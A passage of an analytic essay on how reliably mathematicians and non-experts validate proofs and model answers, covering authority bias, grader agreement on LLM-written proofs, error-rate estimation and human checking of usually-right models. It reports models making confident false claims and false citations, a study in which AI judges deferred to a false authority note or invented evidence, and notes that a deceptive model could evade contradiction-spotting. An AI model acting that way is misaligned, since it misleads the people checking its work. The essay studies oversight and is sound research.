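To explain this pattern, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos propose that readers first evaluate the argument, and that the author's reputation then affects only the uncertainty that remains. The formal proofs left mathematicians with little doubt, so the author's name could have little effect. The informal ones left plenty of doubt, and readers could reasonably think that Gowers or Littlewood would have known of any contrary evidence and mentioned it.

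Littlewood's name did not raise the undergraduates' rating of the diagram, which averaged 34.3 with the name and 40.8 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The proposed explanation is that many students had learned that a picture is never a proof, so they had no doubt about rejecting the diagram. In optional comments, 13 of 36 students made this objection, compared with 2 of 35 mathematicians.

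That may be right, but the researchers came up with the explanation after seeing the data and never measured doubt separately from persuasion. Only about a fifth of participants left comments. Without Littlewood's name, students and mathematicians rated the diagram about equally (40.8 and 36.1), so the ratings are no evidence that the students had less doubt. A better test would be to ask people how sure they were of their verdict before telling them who wrote the argument.

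Under the model, authority should also matter for a formal proof if the proof is hard enough, or the reader hurried enough, that doubts remain. The three experiments didn't test this, but it is the model's most important prediction for arguments written by more capable systems. If it holds, a system's reputation will most influence the readers least able to check its work.

Surveys suggest that mathematicians rely on reputation when they have not checked a proof themselves. Of 118 mathematicians in a survey that Weber and colleagues describe, 72% agreed that it was not uncommon for them to believe a proof was correct because a journal had published it. 83% said it was not uncommon for a trusted author to make them very confident in a proof in a respected journal. Opinion was split on refereeing, which is supposed to provide an independent check. Among the 54 mathematicians with refereeing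 experience, 39% said that a trusted author quite often made them very confident in a manuscript's proof, and 41% disagreed.

In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, Davies, Miller and Infante (2021) wrote short proofs of three elementary results, including one that a hundred consecutive whole numbers can all fail to be prime, and left out some details, such as the definition of a new variable. They first told nine mathematicians that a colleague had presented these proofs in a lecture. The mathematicians generally thought the proofs were good, and one admitted assuming, while reading, that the text would be "correct and good". When they were later told that a student had written the same words, most were more critical.

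This is weaker evidence about authority than it first appears. Everyone saw the colleague's version first, so they already knew the argument when they read the student's. The purpose had also changed, from judging a lecture to giving a student marks out of ten. One mathematician liked gaps in a lecture because they prompt questions from the class, whereas a gap in homework may mean that the student doesn't know how to fill it. The nine mathematicians may not have changed their opinion of the logic, only their standard for how much the author had to write down.

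### A gap that everyone noticed

Mathematicians who read the same text, described to them in the same way, can also disagree because their standards differ. The clearest case is argument 3, which goes straight from n × n = 3x to its conclusion. All eight of Weber's mathematicians noticed that this step lacked a justification and knew the theorem about primes that would provide one. But five judged the argument invalid, two judged it valid, and one said its validity depended on whether the student had already met the theorem.

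The mathematicians' reasons were about what the student was allowed to assume, so their disagreement did not come from failing to spot an error. One of the five who rejected the argument reasoned that the exercise would be silly if the class already had the theorem, so the student could not have been entitled to use it. One of the two who accepted the argument called it correct but perhaps not acceptable from a student on an introductory course.

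Mathematicians also disagreed about Argument 2, which Selden and Selden count as a proof. Of the eight mathematicians in Weber's study and the twelve at Loughborough, 14 accepted it. The one who rejected it in Weber's study objected to the awkward wording of its first three lines, which introduce 3k as a positive multiple of 3 and then consider 3k + 1 and 3k + 2. Read literally, those lines leave out 1 and 2. Some readers would call that a slip and others an incomplete proof. It's not known whether the five at Loughborough who didn't accept the argument had the same complaint.

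### One calculus argument and 109 mathematicians

Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, took the question to a much larger group. They asked 109 research mathematicians to judge an argument that the integral of 1/x is the natural logarithm, of the same type as argument 5. George, in *The Integral of 1/x*, sets out a derivation along similar lines. For any power n other than −1, the area under the curve tⁿ between 1 and b is

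(bⁿ⁺¹ − 1) / (n + 1).

The formula divides by zero at n = −1, but its value approaches the logarithm of b as n approaches −1. For b = 2 and n = −0.99, it gives 0.6956, and the logarithm of 2 is 0.6931. Since tⁿ also approaches 1/t, the area under 1/t appears to be the logarithm of b.

The conclusion is true, but the last step assumes that the limit of the areas is the area under the limiting curve, which isn't always the case. For example, a block of height k that stands between 0 and 1/k always has area 1. As k grows, the block gets thinner, and the height at any fixed point eventually drops to 0 and stays there. So the limit of the areas is 1, but the area under the limiting curve is 0.

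The step is valid for powers of t, and the proof takes one line. When b is greater than 1, tⁿ and 1/t differ by at most |bⁿ⁺¹ − 1| between 1 and b, and this bound approaches 0 as n approaches −1. The argument that the 109 mathematicians read did not include any such justification.

Twenty-nine of the 109 mathematicians (27%) judged the argument valid, and 80 judged it invalid. Half of the applied mathematicians accepted it, compared with 17% of the pure mathematicians. Those who rejected it were more confident in their verdicts than those who accepted it.

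At most five of the 29 seem to have accepted the argument because they missed the problem. The researchers told all the participants that a mathematician had criticised the argument for swapping the limit and the integral, and more than 80% agreed that the criticism was reasonable. But even after the swap had been pointed out, 24 of the 29 said that it did not make the argument invalid.

Weber and colleagues report that 24% of the other 80 mathematicians (about 19 people) also said that the swap alone was not enough to make the argument invalid. So around 43 of the 109 took that view once they had all considered the same criticism, although only 29 had accepted the argument at first. Pointing out the problem left the group more evenly divided than before. Some of the 19 may have had other objections, but oversight is unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement.

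The test isn't conclusive, because people don't like to reverse a verdict they have just given. Someone who had missed the swap might have decided on the spot that it didn't matter. The difference between applied and pure mathematicians is also ambiguous, since applied mathematicians may regard the step as routine or may be less used to looking for it. Still, different standards seem to explain most of the disagreement here, and probably all of it for argument 3, where the recordings show that every reader saw the gap.

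### Where mathematicians agree

In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians whether each of five arguments was a proof. There was a strong consensus that typical proofs using standard methods were valid. The mathematicians disagreed about an argument that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but they regarded both as atypical and knew that many colleagues might not share their opinion.

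The two studies are compatible, because they used different sorts of argument. The calculus argument uses a familiar method but omits a justification that the method needs, and mathematicians' standards vary on such omissions. Davies and colleagues note that the participants in Weber and Czocher's study were less tolerant of a gap in a proof meant to establish a new result than in one written for recreation, and that these participants also considered whether the intended reader could fill the gap. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) found that mathematicians broadly agree on what people should say when asked what a proof is, but this agreement does not settle how much an author may leave out.

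The consensus that Weber and Czocher found also covers only valid proofs. It suggests that experts rarely reject a sound, conventional argument, but it provides no evidence on how often they accept a flawed one. The best evidence on that is still that all 20 mathematicians rejected arguments 1, 4 and 6, which each contained a clear mistake.

### What disagreement does to an error rate

When experts disagree about which arguments are flawed, the researcher's choice of answer key can change the error rates more than anything the readers do. All 20 mathematicians judged arguments 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The table shows how their error rates on those five arguments depend on the answer key's treatment of argument 3.

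| Argument 3 counts as | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 7 of 80 (9%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Sound | 0 of 60 (0%) | 18 of 40 (45%) |

The verdicts are the same in both rows. The verdicts on the calculus argument are also fixed, but the error rate depends on whether the argument is sound. If it is flawed, 27% of the mathematicians wrongly accepted it, and if it is sound, 73% wrongly rejected it.

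Disagreement also limits how well anyone can score. If two of the 109 mathematicians were picked at random, one to write the answer key and the other to take the test, their verdicts on the calculus argument would differ 39% of the time, even if neither had overlooked anything. If a tenth of the arguments in a test were like that, a reader who overlooked nothing would still lose about four percentage points of accuracy through differences in standards. That loss hardly matters when students accept half of all flawed arguments, but it is a serious problem for a study meant to show that experts miss fewer than one flaw in twenty.

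Researchers can reduce disagreement among evaluators by telling them who the argument is for and which theorems it may use without proof. They can also ask for the reason behind each verdict. Anyone can check the claim "Line 5 is false, because 9 has no such factor", but whether "Line 3 needs more justification" is correct depends on the intended reader. A researcher who records both as "invalid" can't tell whether someone who accepted the argument missed an error or tolerated a gap.

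## Mathematicians grade proofs written by language models

The experiments so far used short, mostly familiar arguments. People who grade proofs by language models read longer, less familiar ones, but they also have help, such as a reference solution, written rules on what counts as an error and sometimes a second reader. Several projects publish large numbers of these grades, mainly to measure how good the models are. Where two people graded the same proof, the grades also show how much competent readers agree, but not how often they are right.

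### How 13 judges graded 5,062 proofs

For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had six language models attempt 1,010 competition problems. About 84% were at high-school level and the rest at undergraduate level. Thirteen judges graded the 5,062 proofs. Each judge had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, or had reached the last stages of their country's selection for it.

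A judge saw the problem, the official solution if there was one, and the proof, but not the name of the model that wrote it. The judge then marked the proof correct or incorrect and explained the verdict in writing. Guidelines set out how many omissions and slips a correct proof could contain, which should reduce disagreement over the kind of gaps that divided mathematicians in the previous section. Judges could flag a verdict as uncertain, and did so for fewer than 3% of proofs. They could also decline a proof that was outside their expertise or too convoluted, so the grades cover only proofs that a judge felt able to assess.

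The 13 judges made about 5,600 judgments in four weeks, including second readings, which is about 15 a day each even if they took no days off. Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge that judges could not spend hours on each problem. The researchers had tried to choose problems that the models would solve about half the time, and the judges marked 43% of the proofs correct.

### Did machine summaries sway the judges?

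After judges had graded several hundred proofs, the researchers added a summary of each proof to the grading page. The language model o4-mini wrote the summaries and pointed out possible gaps, but was told not to give a verdict. Judges reported that the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors.

To check for bias, Dekoninck and colleagues also had o4-mini grade proofs, and compared how often its verdicts matched the judges' before and after the judges began receiving the summaries. If the judges had begun to defer to o4-mini, agreement should have increased. It did not change significantly, and the researchers conclude that the summaries introduced no bias.

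That conclusion is too strong. If the judges had graded 400 proofs before the change and agreed with o4-mini on 85% of them, a significance test would more likely than not miss a rise of three percentage points. The problems and models also changed during the project, which could have hidden an effect. And if the summaries did make judges more accurate, their agreement with any reasonably good grader should have risen too, so the test apparently missed the benefit that the judges described and could also have missed a bias of the same size.

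The more worrying bias would be a judge reading a step less carefully because the summary listed no problem with it. The researchers could have tested this better by showing the summaries for a random half of the proofs, provided someone could independently establish which proofs were sound. They did leave the summaries out of their experiments on picking the best of several proofs, where o4-mini already made the choice.

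### From an agreement rate to an error rate

Two judges graded about 10% of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of these. Dekoninck and colleagues turn this into an error rate by supposing that each judge is wrong with probability p, independently of the other. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²,

which gives p ≈ 5%.

This treats false acceptances and false rejections as equally likely. But the project's coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most arose because a judge had overlooked an error in the proof. At the other extreme, every disagreement would be a flawed proof that one judge wrongly accepted. Disagreements make up 9.6% of the double-graded proofs, so the first judge would reject and the second accept in half of those, or 4.8% of the total. If judges reject 57% of these proofs, as they do in the whole corpus, the second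 judge would accept 4.8 / 57, or about 8%, of the flawed proofs that the first judge caught.

On that assumption, the false acceptance rate is about 8%. If judges catch 92% of flawed proofs and reject 57% of all proofs, then about 62% of all proofs are flawed, and about 5% are flawed but accepted. Since the judges accepted 43%, roughly one in eight of the proofs in the corpus that a single judge marked correct would be flawed.

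Both calculations also assume that judges miss errors independently. This is unlikely, because an error that one judge finds hard to spot will probably be hard for the other too. The two judges read the same reference solution and, for most of the project, may have read the same machine summary. If neither spots an error, the pair counts as agreeing, so an agreement rate of 90.4% is compatible with any number of flaws that all such judges would miss.

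### Agreement beyond chance

Two graders can also have a high agreement rate without agreeing on which proofs are flawed. If each rejects 5 out of 100 proofs but they never reject the same one, they agree on 90% of the proofs, all of which both accepted.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that would arise if both graders gave their verdicts at random but with their usual frequencies:

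κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two invented graders would agree by chance on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of proofs, so their kappa is slightly below zero. In the Open Proof Corpus, where verdicts are split more evenly, chance agreement is about 51% and kappa is about 0.80.

Agreement was much lower in a project that used research mathematics. For *IMProofBench*, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) collected 77 problems from working mathematicians, and each problem's author graded the models' answers to it. The author saw their own solution beside each answer but not the model's name. The possible grades were 0 (no progress), 1 (minor progress), 2 (major progress) and 3 (a complete solution).

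Several people independently graded the same answers to 18 questions, which gave 144 pairs of grades. The two grades were identical in 56.2% of pairs and within one point in 89.6%, with a kappa of 0.40. These figures imply that about 27% of pairs would match by chance, so the graders agreed 29 percentage points more often than chance, out of a possible 73. These estimates are quite uncertain because the 144 pairs come from only 18 questions and are far from independent.

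The 89.6% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because two people choosing among the four grades uniformly at random would land within one point of each other 62.5% of the time. One point can also separate a complete solution from an incomplete one, which is the difference that matters most to someone deciding whether to rely on a proof.

Kappa penalises every mismatch equally, so a four-grade scale tends to produce a lower value than a choice between correct and incorrect. But the second graders' more limited knowledge also contributed to the disagreement. Schmitt and colleagues examined the discrepancies and found that the second grader sometimes marked a sound solution as wrong because they did not know that a theorem cited by the model existed and applied.

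Schmitt and colleagues expect authors to make this mistake less often on their own questions. That is plausible, but a model may use an approach the author doesn't know. One grader admitted they had been unfamiliar with the models' correct solution, although it was "relatively fundamental".

### Graders agree on the answer more than on the error

The IMProofBench graders also answered eight yes-or-no questions about each solution. Leaving out pairs in which either grader was unsure or thought the question did not apply, they agreed at these rates:

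| Question about the solution | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Correct end result? | 93.7% |
| Understood the problem? | 81.5% |
| Useful progress? | 75.9% |
| Invented facts? | 74.4% |
| Misunderstood a concept? | 74.0% |
| Slip in a calculation? | 70.4% |
| Creative idea? | 68.9% |
| Faulty logic? | 66.7% |

Judging whether the logic is incorrect is the closest of these to validation, and it has the lowest agreement, at 66.7%. How far that exceeds chance depends on how often graders answered yes. If both graders had found incorrect logic in 42% of solutions, the rate Schmitt and colleagues report for Claude Opus 4.6, they would have agreed 51% of the time by chance, and kappa would be only about 0.3.

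An example shows why the end result is so much easier to grade. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems that experts grade from 0 to 7. One problem asks for every strictly increasing function g that takes all real values and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. OpenAI's model o3 tried functions of the form g(x) = ax + b, which requires a² = a + 20 and b = 0. So a is 5 or −4, and only 5 gives an increasing function. The model then gave g(x) = 5x as the unique solution.

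The answer is correct, and two graders can easily confirm it against the reference solution. But o3 ruled out only the other straight lines and did not consider any curves. One grader might record this as incorrect logic and another as a conceptual error about what "find all functions" requires. So some of the disagreement in the table may be about how to label a fault that both graders saw.

*Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, October 2026) avoids the problem of labels by asking where the first error is. Qualified mathematicians checked 600 model-written solutions to university textbook exercises, again with a reference solution. A second mathematician checked 180 of them without seeing the first one's verdicts. The two agreed on whether to accept the solution in 89.4% of cases (kappa 0.771), very close to the figures for the Open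 Proof Corpus.

When both rejected a solution, however, they named the same step as the first error only 52.8% of the time. They were within one step of each other 76.9% of the time, and at least two steps apart in the other 23.1%. In those cases, either the person who named the later step missed a real error, the other objected to an acceptable step, or they applied different standards.

Graders can miss an error and still correctly reject a proof, because many flawed proofs contain several errors. A grader who misses each error 40% of the time, independently of the others, would notice at least one error in 94% of proofs that contain three, but in only 60% of proofs that contain one. A study of weak models could therefore overestimate how well graders would do with stronger models, whose flawed proofs may contain only one error each.

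Schmitt and colleagues found that models are usually "quite economical with their mistakes", adding a single false claim or simplifying assumption that makes the problem much easier. The models present it confidently, for example as a consequence of a well-known result. Different models sometimes take the same shortcut, and an author who grades their answers one after another may take the repetition as confirmation.

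Luong and colleagues give an example from an inequality for four numbers x, y, z and t. The model had two inequalities, which can be written as

- x + y + z + t ≥ 4 ∜(xyzt), which holds for all positive numbers, and
- 2(x + y + z + t) ≥ xyzt.

It concluded that 8 ∜(xyzt) ≥ xyzt, as if it could use the first inequality to replace the sum in the second. But the sum is at least as large as its replacement, so the substitution can make the left side smaller than the right. With 81, 1, 1 and 1, the premises are 84 ≥ 12 and 168 ≥ 81, which are true, but the conclusion is 24 ≥ 81, which is false. Luong and colleagues warn that errors like this are easy to overlook. All three lines look like routine algebra, and only the substitution is wrong.

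Luong and colleagues say little about how well their experts agreed, only that scores in olympiad grading are typically quite consistent. They credit the rubrics, which specify how many points each partial result earns. Graders must still decide how serious an error is. In one solution, a model based its argument on a lemma that was false as stated because it omitted a condition. With the condition restored, the lemma was easy to prove and the rest of the solution worked, so the expert gave the solution 6 out of 7. A judge who could choose only "correct" or "incorrect" would have had a harder decision.

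### Refereeing attempts at research problems

The First Proof project comes closer to ordinary peer review. It gives AI systems problems that mathematicians have solved but whose solutions they have not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of four systems on ten such problems. One system gave no answer to one problem, which left 39 solutions of up to 12 pages each.

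Thirty mathematicians refereed the solutions, with three experts in the relevant field assigned to each problem. Two or three of them reviewed each solution, depending on how intricate it looked to the editors. The referees did much of the work at a two-day meeting in June 2026, where each had about three or four solutions to report on. They did not know which system had written each solution. They rated each one as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or to be rejected, and the editors combined their reports into one rating for each solution.

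Seven of the ten problems had at least one solution that referees placed in the top two categories, which counted as a pass. A solution could pass with errors, because "minor revisions" covers errors that are easy to correct. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reproduces the referees' recommendations and codes minor revisions to citations separately from minor corrections to the mathematics. A proof that needs corrections to the mathematics may not establish its conclusion as written, so on a strict definition it is flawed even though it passed.

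The referees repeatedly complained that the solutions treated routine parts in meticulous detail and skipped over the hardest steps. Some solutions justified a key claim by appeal to "standard arguments", and others cited papers that did not contain the claimed result. A reader who judges rigour by the amount of detail would be misled by such a proof, because the detail is where it is least needed. A false citation also takes a lot of work to check, since the referee has to find the paper and read enough of it to be sure that the result isn't there.

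First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) had about 30 referees score correctness, exposition and attribution separately, which makes it easier to tell a mathematical objection from a complaint about the writing. First Proof (2026) also introduced negative scores, so that a wrong answer would score worse than no answer. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a solution passed if its average correctness score was at least 0.5, and the five systems passed on 9, 7, 4, 3 and 0 of the ten problems. The average doesn't show whether the referees agreed, and these results can't be pooled with those of the second batch because the problems and scoring had changed.

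In both batches, an error that only one referee noticed could affect the result. Such errors are valuable evidence because at least one other expert either missed each of them or did not think it worth reporting. First Proof publishes the referees' reports alongside the solutions, so readers can compare the errors each referee found.

### Estimating the errors that both referees missed

The overlap between two referees' error lists gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. In an invented example, referee A finds 12 errors in a long proof and referee B finds 10, with 6 on both lists. Together they find 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors.

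B found 6 of the 12 errors on A's list, which suggests that B catches about half of all errors. If so, the 10 errors that B found are about half of the total, and the proof contains about 20. Since the referees found 16, about 4 remain. In general, the estimated total is

(errors found by A) × (errors found by B) / (errors found by both).

Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

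The calculation assumes that B is no more likely to find an error that A found than one that A missed. But some errors are much easier to see than others, and both referees tend to find the easy ones. This increases the overlap, so the calculation overestimates how thorough both referees are.

Suppose, in a second invented example, that a proof contains 30 errors. Five are obvious, and both referees find all of them. The other 25 are subtle, and each referee finds 5 of those, with 1 in common. Each list has 10 errors, and 6 are on both. The formula gives 10 × 10 / 6, or about 17 errors in total. The referees found 14 between them, so the formula implies that they missed about 3, but they missed 16.

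Conversation between referees can also increase the overlap. Abouzaid and colleagues let referees ask each other mathematical questions for clarification, though each had to reach their own judgment. Two referees who talk can easily end up examining the same weak step. Referees trained in the same field may take the same false claim for granted, and the overlap between their lists won't reveal an error they all missed.

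The estimate can also be too high. If A concentrates on the first half of a proof and B on the second, few errors will be on both lists, and the formula will overestimate how many remain. Mistaken objections also inflate the estimate, because two referees are unlikely to make the same one. A careful editor can check the objections and discard the mistaken ones, but nobody can add the errors that were too subtle for both referees. So when both referees read the whole proof, the estimate seems more likely to be too low than too high.

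The estimate is even more uncertain when the counts are small. Even if the assumptions held exactly, lists of 12 and 10 errors with 6 in common would be compatible with a total from 16 to about 40. Most of the proofs discussed here contain far fewer errors than that, so the method works better when many proofs are pooled than on a single proof. Counting the overlap also requires deciding when two comments describe the same error. Fang and colleagues found low agreement on the first faulty step, which suggests that this would often be difficult.

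### Agreement is not accuracy

Two graders can agree on every proof and still be wrong about many of them. Internal review had missed mistakes in all eleven OpenAI preprints in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. Adding reviewers with the same blind spots would have increased agreement without catching those mistakes.

None of these grading projects has ground truth on whether each whole proof is sound. What they have is the following:

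- The Open Proof Corpus has official solutions for many problems. A reference solution shows one way to prove the theorem, but a person still has to decide whether a different proof works. The corpus puts GPT-5's accuracy as a grader at 90.8%, "on-par with human performance", but it measures that accuracy against the human verdicts.
- IMProofBench has known answers to most of its follow-up questions, such as the value of a formula for a particular number. Its proofs have only the graders' scores. Of its 77 problems, 23 are open research questions, for which the author may have no solution to compare with.
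- First Proof's second batch has a human proof of every result, which one expert refereed before the test. The verdicts on the AI solutions are the referees' own.
- Fang and colleagues had a third mathematician settle disagreements, along with verdicts given with low confidence. That corrects many errors that one reader caught and the other missed, but none that both missed with confidence.
- IMO-ProofBench treats its experts' scores as the standard.

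A confirmed error is much stronger evidence about a proof than a failure to find one. Researchers can therefore measure false rejections fairly well by checking the graders' objections, but they cannot measure false acceptances from the graders' reports alone.

Researchers can obtain ground truth by planting errors. They take a proof known to be sound, ideally one with a formal version checked in Lean, and change a step so that the argument fails. The share of these altered proofs that graders accept is their false acceptance rate, which includes errors that every grader misses. The proof must need the altered step, because an unused false remark does not make it flawed. The planted errors should also resemble those that models make. A changed sign in a formula is probably much easier to find than a false claim cited as a "well-known result" at the hardest point of the argument.

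In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) collected natural errors to test automatic graders. One collection contains 16 proofs from First Proof's second batch, with 24 errors that the referees identified. It includes only errors that experts found, so it can't be used to measure how many they miss. Another contains 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that their authors later corrected. Barkallah and colleagues point out that these papers may contain further errors that nobody has disclosed, so an automatic grader that reports an unlisted error is not necessarily wrong.

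The second collection could also be used to test people. Its errors come from papers that their authors believed and posted, so each error was missed by at least one expert who had every reason to check. Mathematicians in the relevant fields could referee the papers without knowing where the errors are, which would directly measure the share they miss. The test would still cover only errors that somebody eventually noticed.

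## Non-experts check a model that is usually right

The people who graded model-written proofs knew the subject and often had a reference solution. Most people who ask a model about law or medicine have neither expertise nor a reference answer, though they usually have some idea of how often the model is right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, ran two experiments with people in this position. They told participants that a model was usually but not always correct, and had them use it on questions few could have answered alone.

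Every question had two possible answers, one of them known to be correct. The experiments therefore measured whether people accepted wrong answers, but not whether they accepted flawed arguments.

### Reading arguments for both answers

The first experiment, which Recchia and colleagues describe fully in an extended version (2025), had 192 participants from the recruitment platform Prolific. Each answered four questions, one on contract law, one on evidence law, one on medicine and one on the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model, a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, got exactly three of each participant's four questions right when the researchers asked it directly.

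Participants first estimated the probability that each answer was correct. They then questioned the model freely, without consulting any other source, and gave a new estimate. This took about seven minutes per question. Before questioning the model, half of the participants also read two arguments it had written, one for each answer.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| All participants, before using the model | 55% |
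| Conversation only | 69% |
| Both arguments, then conversation | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |

The group without the arguments did significantly worse than the model alone (p = .003). The group with the arguments did not differ significantly from the model, but it also did not improve significantly more than the group without them.

Participants moved towards the model's answer whether it was right or wrong, but less when it was wrong. For someone who started at 50%, the average shift would have raised confidence in a right answer to 82% and in a wrong one to 69%.

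The model's answer was wrong in 192 cases, one per participant, and participants chose the correct answer in 72 of them (37.5%). In the other 62.5%, they accepted the wrong answer or stayed at 50%. Since participants were right 71% of the time overall, they must have accepted about 82% of the model's right answers.

Even the 72 successes overstate how well participants caught errors. Recchia and colleagues read the conversations and found that the model had switched to the correct answer by itself in 20 cases. In another 12, the participant had clicked the wrong option, already knew the answer, looked it up or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, or 21% of the 192, participants caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from its replies. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that was consistently wrong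 or competently deceptive.

Participants who had read both arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong (p < .001), though the researchers had not planned this comparison. One plausible reason is that they had seen the model argue for both answers, so they knew at least one argument had to be faulty. They also moved less towards the model's answer in general.

### How a gain on rare errors disappears

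The arguments helped on one question in four, so a gain of 16 percentage points on those questions would add only 4 points to overall accuracy, which matches the difference between the two groups in the table. With 384 answers in each group, the true difference could be anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 10. The experiment was too small to show whether the arguments had a modest overall benefit.

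A gain on wrong answers can also be cancelled by a loss on right ones, because anything that makes people more sceptical may lead them to reject more of both. Here is an invented example with 400 questions, of which the model gets 300 right:

| | Without arguments | With arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the model is wrong (100 questions) | 30 | 42 |
| Correct when the model is right (300 questions) | 252 | 240 |
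| Correct in all | 282 | 282 |

When the model is right 75% of the time, a loss of 4 percentage points on the right answers cancels a gain of 12 points on the wrong ones. If the model were right 90% of the time, a loss of only 1.3 points would cancel the same gain. In general, when a share b of the answers is wrong, a loss of gb / (1 − b) on the right answers cancels a gain of g on the wrong ones.

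Recchia and colleagues did not find such a loss in their own data. But each group gave only 288 answers to questions the model got right, so they could easily have missed a loss of a few points.

The participants' probabilities also show that people can score better on average by deferring to a model that is usually right. The group without the arguments did better on a standard measure of how close stated probabilities come to the truth. This group was more confident in the model's answers, most of which were right.

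### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

For the second experiment, the researchers wanted more committed participants with access to independent evidence. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who worked through 48 questions over several weeks at $17.50 a question. A 2023 version of GPT-4 had answered 36 of the questions correctly. In one question, participants chose between two Lojban translations, differing by one word, of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry".

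Participants gave a probability before seeing the model's answer, another after reading the answer and its reasoning, and a third after about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools. Half also received six suggestions from the same model about what to look up, such as the exact meanings of the two Lojban words.

The suggestions did not help. Participants who received them got 73% of the questions right, and the others got 74%. Each person answered many questions, so this null result is more informative than the first experiment's, and it makes a gain of more than about two points unlikely. The groups also did not differ significantly on the questions the model got wrong. Experts reviewed the suggestions for those questions and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert in a helpful direction.

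In both groups, average confidence in the model's answer rose when participants read it and again after they did their research, even on the 12 questions where the answer was wrong. The increase was smaller for wrong answers than for right ones, so participants did learn something. Confidence also rose among the 39 people in a second wave of the experiment, who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer.

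Participants often became more confident because they had found no evidence against the answer. One participant who accepted a wrong answer wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

That can be sound reasoning in a single case. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time, and research turns up an apparent contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Someone who finds no contradiction should raise their confidence from 75% to 80%, and someone who finds one should lower it to 33%. Across all the wrong answers, average confidence should fall from 75% to 66%. Whatever the percentages, people who weigh evidence correctly should not on average become more confident in wrong answers. The participants did, so either they weighed the evidence badly or the evidence on these 12 questions was unusually misleading.

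### Confirmation bias or automation bias?

Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs and discount information that conflicts with them. They suggest that participants became more confident in the final answer whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it.

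The experiment can't distinguish the two biases, because participants' belief in the answer came from a machine and both biases predict that they would trust it too much after their research. The jump in confidence when they first read the answer doesn't settle which bias is responsible either, because trusting a source that is usually right is reasonable. A better test would attribute the same answers to a model for some participants and to a human expert for others, much as the experiments on authority showed or hid mathematicians' names. If confidence in wrong answers rose equally in both groups, automation bias could not be the main explanation.

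The experiment also doesn't rule out misleading evidence, since a source that misled the model might mislead a person too. Testing this would require people to research the same questions without seeing the model's answers. Recchia and colleagues recruited ten such people, who got 73% right, but they were not randomly assigned and are too few to settle the question. Their scores varied much more than those of the other participants, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the model's answers. Seeing those answers may have moved nearly everyone's score towards the model's own 75%.

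If so, the participants lost the evidence that independent agreement provides. Suppose that on two-choice questions a person working alone is right 73% of the time, the model is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. They would agree on 62% of the questions, and 89% of their shared answers would be correct. Agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is correct if the person has read the model's answer first.

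AI evaluators have a similar weakness. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges tools to check other systems' work, along with a false note attributed to an authority. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge got right without it. Some judges checked the work, reached the correct conclusion and then deferred to the note. Others stopped at the first sign that supported the note, or invented evidence. The freelancers recorded their screens during their research, so researchers could look for the first two patterns in people too.

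### Beating the rule "always accept"

An evaluator who accepts every answer is right as often as the model. This accuracy is the deference baseline, and evaluators who score below it would have been right more often if they had accepted every answer.

Take a model that is right 90 times out of 100. An evaluator who catches 5 of the 10 wrong answers gains 5 points over the baseline but loses a point for every right answer they reject. To come out ahead, they must reject fewer than 5 of the 90 right answers, or 5.6%. For a two-choice question, where rejecting one answer means choosing the other, the general condition is

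r < (1 − a) × b / (1 − b),

where a is the false acceptance rate, r the false rejection rate and b the share of wrong answers. An evaluator who catches half the errors can afford to reject 16.7% of right answers if the model is right 75% of the time, but only 0.5% if it is right 99% of the time.

Participants in the first experiment caught 37.5% of the wrong answers, so they had to reject fewer than 12.5% of the correct ones to score better than if they had accepted every answer. They rejected about 18%. With the same error rates and a model that was right 90% of the time, they would score 78%, twelve points below what they would get by accepting every answer.

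In that example, 7.8% of the accepted answers would be wrong, compared with 10% if nobody checked. Because checking would also reject some right answers, it would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did more than about four times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

Beating the baseline also doesn't prove that someone can validate a model's arguments. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 questions out of 100 and accepts the model's answers to the other 60. If the model is right 70% of the time on both sets, the person scores 82% without finding a fault in its reasoning. This advantage disappears once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

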